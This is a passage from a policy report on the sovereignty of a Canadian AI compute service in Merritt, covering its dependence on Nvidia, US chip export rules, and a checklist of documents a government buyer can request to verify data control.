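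ITIF suggests first asking which systems need this much control, because very secure systems tend to suit ordinary commercial users poorly. A department that uses Cohere to summarise public committee meetings has little to lose from an American warrant. But the present evidence about Merritt is not good enough for tax files, police records or cabinet papers.

### Dependence on Nvidia

Nvidia doesn't need to see a customer's files to supply a GPU, and investigators would have little reason to ask it for them. The danger with chips is losing the supply. A Canadian operator could have complete legal control of its data and still be unable to replace its GPUs.

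The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips mainly to keep them from China and certain other countries. It has generally allowed sales to Canadian companies without a licence. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited sales to most of the world but exempted Canada and 17 other allies from the caps on quantity. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind that rule. Canada has had good access, but the US government can change that, and it has revised its chip rules often enough that HIVE should check them before each delivery.

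Once the racks are in Merritt, a new export ban would take longer to cause harm. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips had no "kill switches", so the GPUs should keep running. But BUZZ would need replacement parts, drivers and security fixes. If 3% of the remaining GPUs failed each year and BUZZ could not replace them, the cluster would lose about 200 of its 2,304 GPUs over three years. A government customer would probably leave before then, because it couldn't keep using software with known security holes.

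Assembly by Hypertec helps with some of this because its engineers can inspect machines, repair servers and hold spare parts in Canada. Their experience would also be useful if Canada later bought chips from another supplier. Local assembly does not make the GPUs Canadian or remove them from US export controls, which can still apply after a company builds American chips into a server abroad. Hypertec also can't manufacture a replacement GPU or rewrite Nvidia's internal software.

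Changing suppliers would be slow and would not necessarily end the dependence. AMD, the main alternative for large clusters, is also American. McIntyre has reported that Tenstorrent, a chip company founded in Toronto, is lobbying Ottawa for data centre funding and sovereign AI contracts. Its chips could eventually give Canada more choice, but they can't simply replace the GPUs in Merritt's racks. During this contract, the practical protections are a good stock of spares and the ability to move Cohere's models to another site.

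### What a government buyer should ask for

A ministry can test most of the sovereignty claim with documents that the suppliers should already have, or could produce before a sale.

| Document | What it should establish |
|---|---|
| Ownership chart for Cohere, BUZZ and HIVE | Where each company is incorporated and managed, who controls the votes, and who owns the GPUs |
| Relevant parts of the loan agreement | Who the lender is, and whether it could take over the cluster or sell it to a foreign owner |
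| Signed contracts for the service, with prices removed if necessary | Which company is the provider, which subcontractors it uses, and who is responsible for a breach |
| Map of all data, including logs, backups and support requests | What leaves Canada, and when the supplier deletes each kind of data |
| List of everyone with administrator access | Each person's employer and country, with records of when they logged in |
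| Encryption design and test results | Who holds the keys, and where readable data appears |
| Opinions from Canadian and American lawyers | Which companies a US court could reach, and what they could be forced to produce |
| Foreign-demand policy and figures on past demands | Whether the supplier tells customers, challenges orders and reports how many it receives |
| Independent security assessment | Whether the service at Merritt meets federal rules for the type of information involved |
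| List of chips, software licences and spare parts | What depends on Nvidia, and how long the cluster could run without new supplies |
| Exit plan with the results of a trial move | Whether the ministry could continue its work at another site |

The assessment has to cover the Merritt service itself. Any security certificate that Cohere holds for another cloud, or that Bell holds for its building, would not show who can log in to BUZZ's machines.

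If the suppliers won't share everything, the ministry should press hardest for the administrator list and the data map. With those two documents, it can see who can read its information and then ask lawyers which courts could give those people orders. Without the documents, it should keep sensitive files off the service, wherever the companies have their headquarters.
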